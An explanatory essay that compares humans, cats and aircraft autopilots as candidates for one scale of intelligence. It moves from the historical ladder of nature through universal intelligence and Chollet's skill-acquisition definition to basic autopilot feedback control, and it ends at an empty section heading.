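# Ranking the intelligence of humans, cats and autopilots

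## What it means to rank a human, a cat and an autopilot

Several fields compare the intelligence of people, animals and machines. Comparative psychologists give similar tasks to different species, psychometricians (who design and study mental tests) compare people with one another, and computer scientists compare programs with people and sometimes with animals. Outside these fields, many people already have a rough ranking in mind, with humans above cats and cats above aircraft autopilots, which keep an aircraft on a set path by measuring and correcting errors. This ranking implies a single scale of intelligence, on which a dog or a chess program should also have a place.

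Some people act on such rankings. In The American Scholar's *Are You Smarter Than My Cat?*, the columnist Jess Love describes giving up eating any animal smarter than the family cat, a rule that spared octopuses and every mammal except rodents. Friends protested that no cow is smarter than a cat. Love's only answer was "gut feel", and Love called it "as futile as it is irresistible" to rank animals with such different bodies and surroundings.

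A useful working definition of *intelligence* is the ability to achieve goals in a range of environments, but there are many others. Rosenbloom noted in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) that the computer scientist Shane Legg had listed 71. The choice of definition matters more for testing the argument than for stating it.

### The argument

The everyday ranking rarely comes with its reasons attached. Spelled out, they run roughly like this:

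1. If one candidate can solve more kinds of problem than another, it is the more intelligent of the two.
2. Humans can solve more kinds of problem than cats.
3. Cats can solve more kinds of problem than autopilots.
4. So humans are more intelligent than cats, and cats are more intelligent than autopilots.
5. So intelligence comes in degrees, and species and machines stand in an order.

The ranking depends mostly on the link between range and intelligence, which has a respected precedent. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, thought it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems. Macphail was writing about animals, so applying the rule to machines is a further step. The idea that intelligence comes in degrees is also common. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, a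 critique of current comparative psychology, the field's dominant view is that general cognitive capacities vary continuously across the tree of life.

Saying that a human can solve "more kinds of problem" than a cat has to mean that the human's list is longer, not that it includes everything on the cat's. No human can catch a mouse in a dark barn with teeth and bare hands as well as a cat can. Likewise, a cat's list cannot include everything on an autopilot's, because a cat cannot hold an aircraft at a set altitude at all. But the length of a list depends on who divides up the problems. Holding altitude, heading and speed could be one kind of problem or three. An engineer who drew up the list from a flight manual would credit the autopilot with many kinds of problem and the cat with none.

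The last step also claims more than the earlier ones. A human, a cat and an autopilot may all fit on one scale of intelligence even if not every intelligent system does.

There are three main objections to the argument. Some people deny that intelligence comes in degrees in the way the argument needs. They say humans, the species we know best, differ so little from one another that they give hardly any sign of a graded scale. Others would exclude the autopilot because it is a fixed-function system, meaning that its designers set how it turns inputs into actions and its own experience never changes that. On this view, ranking it below a cat is like ranking a cookbook below a cook. Still others deny that there is a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom The New Atlantis quotes, lists eight animals, including a cat, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has scientific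 evidence for ranking them on one ascending scale.

### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

How much damage these objections do depends on the kind of order the argument needs. Height puts people in a *total order*. Take any two people, and either one is taller or they tie. Height is also transitive: if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. Rock, paper and scissors fail that second condition, which is why nobody can rank them even though every pair has a winner. (Mathematicians have a separate name for a total order that allows ties, but the difference does no work here.)

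A *partial order* keeps transitivity but drops the requirement that any two candidates be comparable. One example is the relation "fits inside" among cardboard boxes. A shoebox fits inside a packing crate, but a long flat box and a short tall one may each be too big for the other in some direction, so neither fits. Measuring them more carefully would not make them comparable.

The partial order that matters most for intelligence comes from *dominance*. If sᵢ(x) is the score of candidate x on task i, then x dominates y when sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) on every task and sᵢ(x) > sᵢ(y) on at least one. A flat that is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another dominates it, so the tenant can choose without deciding what a square metre is worth. If one flat is cheaper and the other is larger, neither dominates, and the tenant has to weigh price against size.

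A single task can break dominance, so one candidate is less likely to dominate another over a long list of tasks. Suppose each task were a fair coin toss between two candidates, with no ties. The chance that one of them dominates the other over n tasks would be 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 2 for two tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. Dominance is more likely than this on real tasks, because an animal that does well on one puzzle may well do well on the next. But someone who tests candidates on many tasks should still expect to find pairs that dominance cannot rank.

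Macphail drew a similar distinction between two ways one animal species might do worse than another. If it did worse across the whole range of problems but could eventually solve them all, Macphail thought this would support the view that some mechanisms of intelligence serve nearly every problem. If it did worse on some problems and equally well on the rest, that would suggest that the problems it did worse on draw on a mechanism of their own.

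Humans, cats and autopilots do not form a dominance order, because a cat is better than a human at catching a mouse in a barn and an autopilot is better at holding an aircraft at its altitude. Ranking all three requires deciding which tasks count and how much. The result need not be arbitrary. If almost every sensible list of tasks puts the human above the cat, the choice of list hardly matters for that pair. It may matter much more for the cat and the autopilot.

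### "Smarter" and "far smarter"

A ranking can place a human above a cat in intelligence, but it doesn't measure the gap between them, so it can't show that a human is *far* smarter.

Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*. They give the order of the runners but not the size of the gaps between them. Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an *interval scale*, on which differences can be compared, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Weight forms a *ratio scale*. Its zero means no weight, so a six-kilogram cat weighs twice as much as a three-kilogram one in any unit.

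A claim based on a scale is meaningful only if it stays true under every rewriting of the numbers that the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any rewriting that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only x → ax + b, and a ratio scale only x → ax, with a positive in both cases. Suppose a tester gives the autopilot 1, the cat 2 and the human 3. If the scale is ordinal, the tester could record the same findings as 1, 2 and 100, or as 1, 99 and 100. The human leads the cat by 98 points in the first of these versions and by 1 point in the second, so ordinal scores are no evidence of how much more intelligent the human is.

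The number of candidates ranked between a cat and a human depends on which others the tester included, so it can't show how far apart the two are. If dogs rank between cats and humans, then including two hundred breeds of dog would put two hundred more places between the cat and the human without changing either of them.

Calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another also requires a scale with a true zero. A stone might mark that zero, but people already disagree about whether a thermostat scores zero or slightly above it, so I wouldn't expect much agreement on ratio claims.

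### The ladder of nature

The best-known attempt to put all living things in one order is Aristotle's, set out in the *Historia Animalium* in the fourth century BC. Later writers called it the *scala naturae* (the ladder of nature) or the great chain of being. Marino (2003), in *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?*, lists its rungs from bottom to top as lifeless objects, plants, "lower" animals such as invertebrates, "higher" animals such as vertebrates, humans, angels and, in many versions, a deity. In China, the naturalist Li Shizhen used a similar order in the *Bencao Gangmu*, arranging animals from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans. According to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin*, Li described this order as running "from humble to noble".

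These were rankings of perfection or worth, and intelligence was at most part of that. *From the Chain of Being to the Ladder of Creation* describes the original chain as a fixed hierarchy, whose regular structure people took as evidence of a Creator's rational plan. In the late eighteenth century, writers turned it into a history of life progressing towards the human form. The chapter also describes how people used the chain to justify ranking human races with whites at the top.

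Doubts about the ladder are older than Darwin. *Categorizing Ideas about Trees* recounts that in 1766 the zoologist Peter Simon Pallas argued against any linear scale of beings and described a branching tree instead, though he never drew it. Darwin's theory later explained how the branching happens. Psychologists nevertheless kept using the ladder in their laboratories for another century, and in 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the practice in a paper subtitled "Why there is no theory in comparative psychology".

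Their main example was the work of the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, which Macphail describes. Bitterman and colleagues gave learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, and classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". On spatial problems, the rats, monkeys, pigeons and turtles were all ratlike. On visual problems, the turtles were fishlike, and so were the pigeons in one of the two kinds of test. The results fall into a neat order, and Bitterman described them as what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale", the supposed ranking of animals by evolution.

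Hodos and Campbell replied that there is no such scale. Living species sit at the tips of the branches of an evolutionary tree, and no tip is higher than another. A goldfish is not an ancestor of a rat, so comparing the two cannot show how intelligence evolved. The animals, in the words that Macphail quotes, "are not representative of a common evolutionary lineage". Primates, in a passage that Marino reproduces, are "only one of the many lines of vertebrates" alive today. Dewey argues in an introductory psychology textbook that lining up rat, cat, monkey and human suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, which there is no reason to expect.

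Macphail accepted the criticism, and it seems right about descent, but it doesn't rule out ranking humans and cats. Giraffes are taller than zebras, although neither descends from the other. A writer in the science magazine Mètode correctly states that evolution does not order species by intelligence or any other trait, but people can still measure species and order them by height. If evolution had followed a single path towards the human mind, it would have produced a single order of intelligence. Because evolution branched, testers have to look for such an order, and they may not find one. The psychologist R. B. Lockard, whom Macphail also quotes, expected them to fail. He wrote in 1971 that what people used to call intelligence looks like "an aggregate of special abilities", each a response to the problems of a particular way of life.

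Some comparative psychologists wanted to keep more of the ladder than this. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defended ranking animals by grade, meaning level of organisation, regardless of ancestry. ("Anagenetic" refers to progressive change in evolution.) One version, which Greenberg took from the psychologist T. C. Schneirla, ranks animals by how flexible their behaviour is, on five levels with all primates at the top. Greenberg proposed splitting the top level into primates that use no language, apes that do, and humans. Greenberg also quoted the theorists Saunders and Ho, who thought that counting the kinds of component in an organism gave a "practicable partial ordering of species". A partial ordering can leave some pairs of species unranked. Greenberg conceded that many orderly arrangements are possible, and a criterion that gives humans their own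 level produces only one of them.

### A ranking by prediction

None of these schemes has a place for an autopilot, which was designed and has no ancestors. In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a scheme that could include one. Their seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They ignored what an object is made of and looked only at its output and how that relates to its input. They sorted behaviour by a series of yes-or-no questions.

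| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its action? | Active behaviour | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Does the action aim at some final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the action on the way? | Feedback: a machine steering towards a moving light | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
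| Does the action aim at where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

The cat has a place in the ranking because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be, rather than where it is. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction, since the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. They thought the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction. They suggested that humans might be capable of "quite high orders", and that this could be part of the difference between humans and other mammals.

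The essay set out a ranking with room for humans, cats and machines more than eighty years ago. It does not mention autopilots, but its definitions cover them. An autopilot that only corrects its errors would count as active, purposeful and guided by feedback. It would sit with the amoeba, one step below the cat, which agrees with the everyday order.

The essay's ranking does not place every machine below the cat. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that examples of predictive control devices were easy to find, and those would rank level with the cat or above it. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build one such device, an anti-aircraft predictor. It had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. That involves both the path of the aircraft and the flight of the shell, so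 it seems to count as second-order prediction under the essay's rule. If so, the predictor would rank above a cat and level with a person throwing stones.

Most people would take this as a fault in the ranking rather than a discovery about gun-aiming devices. The orders of prediction measure the level of performance on one kind of task, but the argument about humans, cats and autopilots concerns how many kinds of task a candidate can handle. Second-order prediction also involves only one more path than first-order prediction, and nothing in the scheme makes it twice as intelligent, so the orders are at best an ordinal scale of intelligence.

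Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that each of their divisions "singles out arbitrarily one feature", and that one could just as well sort behaviour by whether it is continuous or by whether its output is proportional to its input. They defended their choice partly on the grounds that it pointed towards a series of increasingly complex tests of behaviour and showed that one method of analysis could apply to both organisms and machines.

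Rosenbloom has more recently proposed a scheme that includes breadth again. It has three levels, each containing the one before. *Immediate intelligence* is choosing the best action now, given one's goals, memories and sensations. *Cumulative intelligence* adds learning over a lifetime, and *full-spectrum intelligence* adds many other human capacities, including language, self-awareness and the ability to work on a broad range of goals. An autopilot could at most approximate the lowest level, while a cat, which learns, arguably belongs at the middle one. The levels form a total order, but actual minds and machines only approximate them, in different respects and to different extents, so Rosenbloom describes the result as a space of possible intelligences rather than a line.

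## Choosing a measure that applies to animals and machines

The best-known measure of intelligence is IQ, but it only compares a person with other people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes how it works. Testers originally found the age at which a child's score would be typical, divided it by the child's real age, and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers now fit the scores of a large group to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84% of the group.

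A tester could do the same for cats. But if a cat scored 130 among cats and a person scored 90 among people, nobody could tell from those scores which was more intelligent. Putting cats and people in one group would not help much, because adding pigeons that did badly would raise every cat's and person's score without making any of them more intelligent. Machines make this worse because, as Legg and Hutter point out, some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and new technology would keep changing the group.

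The questions don't transfer either. Repeating a list of digits is hard enough to distinguish between people, but it is trivial for a computer, and a cat can't follow the instructions. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) call human tests "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a learning algorithm. Testers can use different tests for children and adults because both groups have much the same senses and live in much the same world, which is not true of a cat and an autopilot.

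### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, one that would give a system the same score whatever other systems existed. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that idea mathematically to produce a measure they called *universal intelligence*.

An *agent* is anything that takes in what has happened so far and produces an action. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons, and how it works inside makes no difference. An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment sends an observation, the agent acts, and the cycle repeats. Engineers use the same framework under other names to describe a controller and the thing it controls, so an autopilot counts as an agent.

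The agent also needs a goal. A tester can explain a task to a person but not to a cat. Animal trainers get round this by giving food for the right behaviour, and Legg and Hutter do much the same. The environment sends a number called the *reward* with each observation, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that a low score doesn't show whether the agent never found out what the task was or understood it and failed.

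In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a good agent will notice after a few rounds and start guessing 2.

### Measuring success

The next step is to score how well an agent does in one environment. If the score is the sum of the agent's rewards, which of two agents ranks higher can depend on when the adding stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead, with 936 against about 900.

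Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by considering only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent continues. Later rewards must eventually become tiny, so each environment sets its own balance between early and late success. The agent's *value* in an environment, V, is its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

The "wide range of environments" then becomes every environment of this kind that a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance. This breadth is deliberate. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

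### Weighting the environments

There are infinitely many such environments, so a measure cannot give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing *Occam's razor*, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth term is 58, which would earn no credit on the test.

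To measure simplicity, they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition requires a *reference machine*, a fixed computer that can run any possible program if it is in the right code.

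Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment and the sum runs over all of them. A 2-bit environment has a weight of 1/4, a 5-bit one has 1/32 and a 20-bit one has less than a millionth.

Complexity here is different from difficulty. An extremely complex environment could give full reward whatever the agent did. It would be as easy as an environment can be, but it would still count for little in the measure because its description is long.

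### The order of agents

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank several agents, mostly by argument rather than calculation. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, and only one that was trying to fail would do worse. Some environments will reward random actions, but the agent can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue also gets a very low score. Its value in chess is high, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue does nothing useful elsewhere. It ranks below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner repeats whatever has worked best after the same observation, and otherwise acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can pick up simple patterns in a great many environments.

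The basic learner fails at a game that rewards it for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because its table doesn't include its previous action. A learner that also records the last two rounds can solve this game, so it ranks higher. A learner that looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down. A climb and a slide earn more than five times as much as two rests, but a learner that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

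AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, K, for every input.

The comparison between Deep Blue and the basic learner somewhat supports ranking cats above autopilots. An autopilot, like Deep Blue, does well in one complicated environment, while a cat can learn from rewards in many. But Legg and Hutter don't rank cats, and they admit they don't know where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but in more complex ones, brains that evolved to handle information from human senses might do no better than some learning programs. They think finding out would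 take experiments.

The measure also puts little weight on most of what people and cats do well. On any ordinary reference machine, a program that describes a barn with a mouse in it would be very long, so a cat's skill at hunting there would add almost nothing to its score. The same is true of a human's skill at building bridges. Nearly all of the score comes from environments that take only a few dozen bits to describe. A human may therefore score only slightly higher than a cat despite being much more capable in the real world.

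### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments: two simple games, and keeping an aircraft on course. A flight specialist flies perfectly but is hopeless at both games. A simple learner does moderately well at the games but can't fly. The table gives each agent's value in each environment, and the length of the shortest program for each environment on two reference machines. All the figures are invented, and a real flight simulator would need far more than 12 bits.

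| Environment | Specialist's value | Learner's value | Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Second game | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Flight | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

On the first machine, the specialist's total is 2^(−12) × 1, or about 0.00024. The learner's is 0.5 × (2^(−2) + 2^(−5)), or about 0.141, nearly 600 times as much. On the second machine, the specialist's total is 2^(−1) × 1 = 0.5 and the learner's is 0.5 × (2^(−6) + 2^(−9)), or about 0.0088. The specialist leads by a factor of more than 50, although neither agent has changed.

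An engineer could easily build the second machine from the first. On the second machine, the single digit 1 runs the flight environment, and anything after the digits 0000 runs as a program for the first machine. This makes the program for each game four bits longer. The second machine can still run everything the first can, so it qualifies as a reference machine.

In most of the theory of program length, the choice of machine makes little difference. If one machine can imitate another using an extra program, switching between them changes K by at most the length of that program. Hernández-Orallo (2026) warns in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the extra program can be as long as a full interpreter from one machine's code to the other's. Even so, a fixed number of bits hardly matters when the shortest description is a million bits long. But in universal intelligence, K is in an exponent,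 so shortening the flight environment's program by 11 bits multiplies its weight by 2,048, and the environments with the shortest programs dominate the sum.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. They also thought that natural choices of machine would have little effect on the order of their simple agents.

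### How any agent can come out on top

Eight years later, Hutter and the computer scientist Jan Leike proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any agent whose behaviour a program can reproduce, some reference machine brings the agent's universal intelligence arbitrarily close to the maximum for that machine. This applies even to an agent that does nothing.

They also give a simpler example of how much the choice of reference machine can matter. In one environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", which gives full reward forever, or to "hell", which gives none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, almost regardless of what they do afterwards.

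The full proof threatens the agent with hell at every step:

1. Pick any computable agent, such as an autopilot, and call it the favourite.
2. Define an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments while the agent does exactly what the favourite would do. After the first departure, it gives no more reward.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the weight and leaves the usual mixture only a tiny share.
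4. An agent that has copied the favourite so far can't tell the two apart, because both look the same until it departs. If it departs, it can hope for reward only from the tiny share. If it keeps copying, it can expect more, unless the favourite's own prospects are very poor.
5. The best agent for this machine therefore copies the favourite until the remaining rewards are too small to matter. So the favourite scores almost as much as the best agent.

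By the same method, AIXI can score near the bottom if its reference machine differs from the tester's. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other when every computable environment counts, so dominance can't replace weights as a way to order two agents. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that leads them to that point, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. Another environment does the reverse. The agent that ranks higher can therefore depend on which of these environments the reference machine gives nearly all the weight. If any reference machine is allowed, two agents that act differently while there is still reward to gain have no fixed order.

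*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the normal practice in algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of program length, as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Rankings by universal intelligence cannot meet that standard because they can change with the choice of machine.

### Natural reference machines

One could reply that these machines are contrived, because nobody would build a general-purpose computer with a special one-digit instruction for flying an aircraft or a built-in threat of hell. Universal intelligence may work well enough on natural machines.

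This seems right for the crudest cases. On a plain machine with a small set of basic instructions, the basic learner should stay above Deep Blue, because a specialist's one complicated environment probably wouldn't outweigh all the simple environments in which a learner does better. But "natural" needs a definition, and attempts to define it have not gone well. Leike and Hutter describe one by Markus Müller, who looked for machines that other machines can imitate with short programs. He tried to find a stable long-run distribution over machines, with each machine simulating others according to how short the necessary programs were, but found that no such distribution exists.

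A simpler test is to start with an ordinary machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. Their own rigged machines also pass part of this test easily. If the tiny share in the proof is about a thousandth, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the rigged one, the extra program has to describe the agent that the rigged machine favours, so rigging a machine for a simple agent takes fewer bits than rigging it for a complicated one. The rules for a basic autopilot might fit on a page, while nobody could write down everything a cat would do. A limit on extra bits might therefore rule out a machine rigged for the cat and accept one rigged for the autopilot.

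The problem remains open. The same weights appear in Solomonoff induction, a theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that many see the choice of machine as a main challenge for that theory. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) says that if some class of machines is especially good for induction, it must not allow arbitrary weights. This is only a partial answer, because it doesn't identify a natural machine.

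Hernández-Orallo instead uses large language models as reference machines. A phrase such as "the kings and queens of England" is then a short program for a long list, because the model has already learned the list from human writing. On a machine without that knowledge, the program would have to spell out every name. The approach gives testers a reason for their choice of machine, and it has produced a practical test for language models. But it also measures simplicity by the standards of human culture, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid, so it seems poorly suited to comparing a human with a cat.

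### Why simple environments should count more

Even the perfect reference machine would not explain why simpler environments deserve more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for thinking that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. In their view, science suggests that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout the universe.

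Machine learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, which can take less computation and predict new data better. Those reasons can hold even if the truth is complex, so they don't show that an agent is more likely to meet a simple environment than a complex one.

The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, since K is exact once someone chooses a reference machine. But its exact meaning depends on which machine they choose. On the second machine in the flight example, flying an aircraft is the simplest task.

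There is also a mathematical reason to give very complex environments little weight. The weights must add up to a finite total, and only finitely many programs have any given length, so the weights have to shrink towards zero as programs get longer. This doesn't explain why the weights should halve with each bit, or why a 2-bit environment should count more than a 12-bit one. The ranking of the specialist and the learner depends on those relative weights.

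The weights matter because without them there may be no ranking. The "no free lunch" theorem states that any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, recount how the AI researcher François Chollet used it to argue that no intelligence is general over all possible tasks. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. Their reply is correct, but it means the whole ranking depends on the weights that Dominitz and Manski question.

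Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, where a person first rules out any option that another option dominates. They stress that no single way of choosing among the rest is best. Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment counts, ruling out dominated options eliminates no agent. To rank any agent above another, a tester therefore has to narrow the range of environments or defend a way of weighting them.

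*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, calls universal intelligence "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. A tester can calculate this score, but first has to choose the tasks and set the weights. Holm and Banerjee think that any comparison between humans and animals involves such a choice. Dogs are much better than people at processing smells and sounds. Holm and Banerjee argue that people consider themselves more intelligent because they define intelligence by the tasks that matter to them.

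### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In 2019, Chollet proposed a different definition of intelligence: how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Suppose two people know equally little about chess, and one becomes a good club player after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand. They end up equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent, at least at chess. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests based on Chollet's work, still uses this definition.

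The definition has four parts. The *scope* is the range of tasks considered. *Priors* are whatever the system has before it starts learning, including instincts and anything its designers built in. *Experience* is the practice or data it gets. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the tasks go beyond what its priors and experience prepared it for. Roughly, a system scores higher if it becomes good at harder, less familiar tasks with fewer priors and less experience. ARC Prize explains that, with unlimited priors or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it can handle anything new.

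Unlike Chollet's definition, universal intelligence doesn't lower an agent's score for prior knowledge. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could store what AIXI would do in every situation it might meet over a limited number of steps. With a large enough table, the program would score almost as well as AIXI on any given reference machine. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result because they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of answers, as long as it works. On Chollet's definition, the table deserves no credit, because whoever filled it in had already worked out the answers.

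A fixed-function autopilot scores zero because all of its skill comes from its designers. It may hold altitude better than any human pilot, but it is no better on its thousandth flight than on its first. A thermostat scores zero for the same reason. An autopilot that adjusted its own settings based on experience would score a little higher.

The cat scores more than zero because it learns. Legg and Hutter mention a cat that has learnt to hide whenever someone says "vet". If it needed only a trip or two to learn this, it learnt very efficiently. Hunting is harder to assess because cats improve with practice but are also born with some of the behaviour they need, and Chollet's definition requires the tester to allow for what is inborn. Nobody has a good way to measure a cat's instincts in the same units as a human's upbringing or a machine's program.

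Humans learn an exceptionally wide range of skills, including how to fly aircraft. But an adult who takes flying lessons already has language, school mathematics and perhaps years of driving, which all count as prior knowledge or experience. A child might therefore score higher than an adult who can do far more. Legg and Hutter raise this puzzle about definitions based on the ability to learn, because children adapt quickly but make mistakes that adults know how to avoid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

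Whether the human outranks the cat still depends on which tasks are in scope. On tasks that involve language, tools and abstract patterns, the human surely learns more from the same preparation. A list of tasks such as stalking, pouncing and finding the way in the dark might give a different result. Chollet's tests don't settle this, because they assume the basic knowledge that humans are born with and are meant to measure a human-like form of intelligence. According to Hernández-Orallo, Chollet's formal definition isn't used in them. People have designed most of the problems by hand and judged their difficulty by how well humans do.

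## Deciding whether autopilots belong in the comparison

Universal intelligence and Chollet's definition both give an autopilot a score, even if it is very low or zero. Some people think an autopilot shouldn't get a score at all, because it isn't the kind of thing that can be intelligent. Whether they are right depends partly on how autopilots work.

### How an autopilot works

The autopilots in most light aircraft control pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and roll (how far the wings tilt). The US aviation regulator's handbook chapter *Automated Flight Control* describes an example in which a plane turns due west, to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot selects the heading and switches on the heading mode. A computer called the flight director reads the current heading and bank angle from sensors, then calculates which way to turn and how far to bank, usually 30 degrees or less. Small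 motors called servos then move the control surfaces.

This is *feedback control*. The controller measures the error (the difference between the current state and the goal), acts to reduce it, and measures again.

Altitude hold works in the same way. In the aircraft that the military manual *TM 1-1510-218-10* covers, the pitch command is proportional to the altitude error. Suppose the pilot has selected 5,000 feet and a gust has pushed the aircraft down to 4,900. Suppose also that the designers chose a *gain* of 0.02, so that each foot of error raises the nose by 0.02 degrees from its position in level flight. (These figures are invented.)

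error = 5,000 − 4,900 = 100 feet

pitch command = 0.02 × 100 = 2 degrees up

An aircraft flying at 240 feet per second (about 142 knots) and pointing 2 degrees higher climbs at roughly 240 × sin 2°, or 8.4 feet per second. After one second, the altitude error is about 92 feet and the command has fallen to 1.8 degrees. The error is about 43 feet after 10 seconds and 8 feet after 30, so the aircraft levels off gently.

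This calculation assumes that the nose moves as soon as the command changes. In practice, a second loop inside the first moves it. If the command is 2 degrees and the pitch sensor reads 0.5, the inner loop has an error of 1.5 degrees and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, to reduce that error. A third loop can check that the servo has moved the elevator far enough. Each inner loop has to be faster than the one around it, because if the nose responded too slowly, the aircraft would still be climbing at 5,000 feet and would overshoot.

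A single fixed gain also has drawbacks. At twice the speed, the same pitch makes an aircraft climb twice as fast, so the designers of the military aircraft made the gain depend on airspeed. If the air sank steadily at 4 feet per second, the aircraft in the example would settle about 48 feet too low, because only an error of that size would produce enough pitch to cancel the sinking. Designers often correct this lasting error by adding a term that grows for as long as the error remains.

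The pilot chooses what the loops aim for by selecting modes. According to *Flight Director Modes*, a page from a Garmin manual, pilots normally select pitch and roll modes separately. They can also arm a mode that later activates automatically. For example, an autopilot can climb in one mode and switch to altitude hold at the selected altitude.

A basic autopilot doesn't check whether the pilot's choice makes sense. The FAA warns that an autopilot in heading mode ignores the programmed route and flies the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot commands a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

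### Autopilots and expert systems

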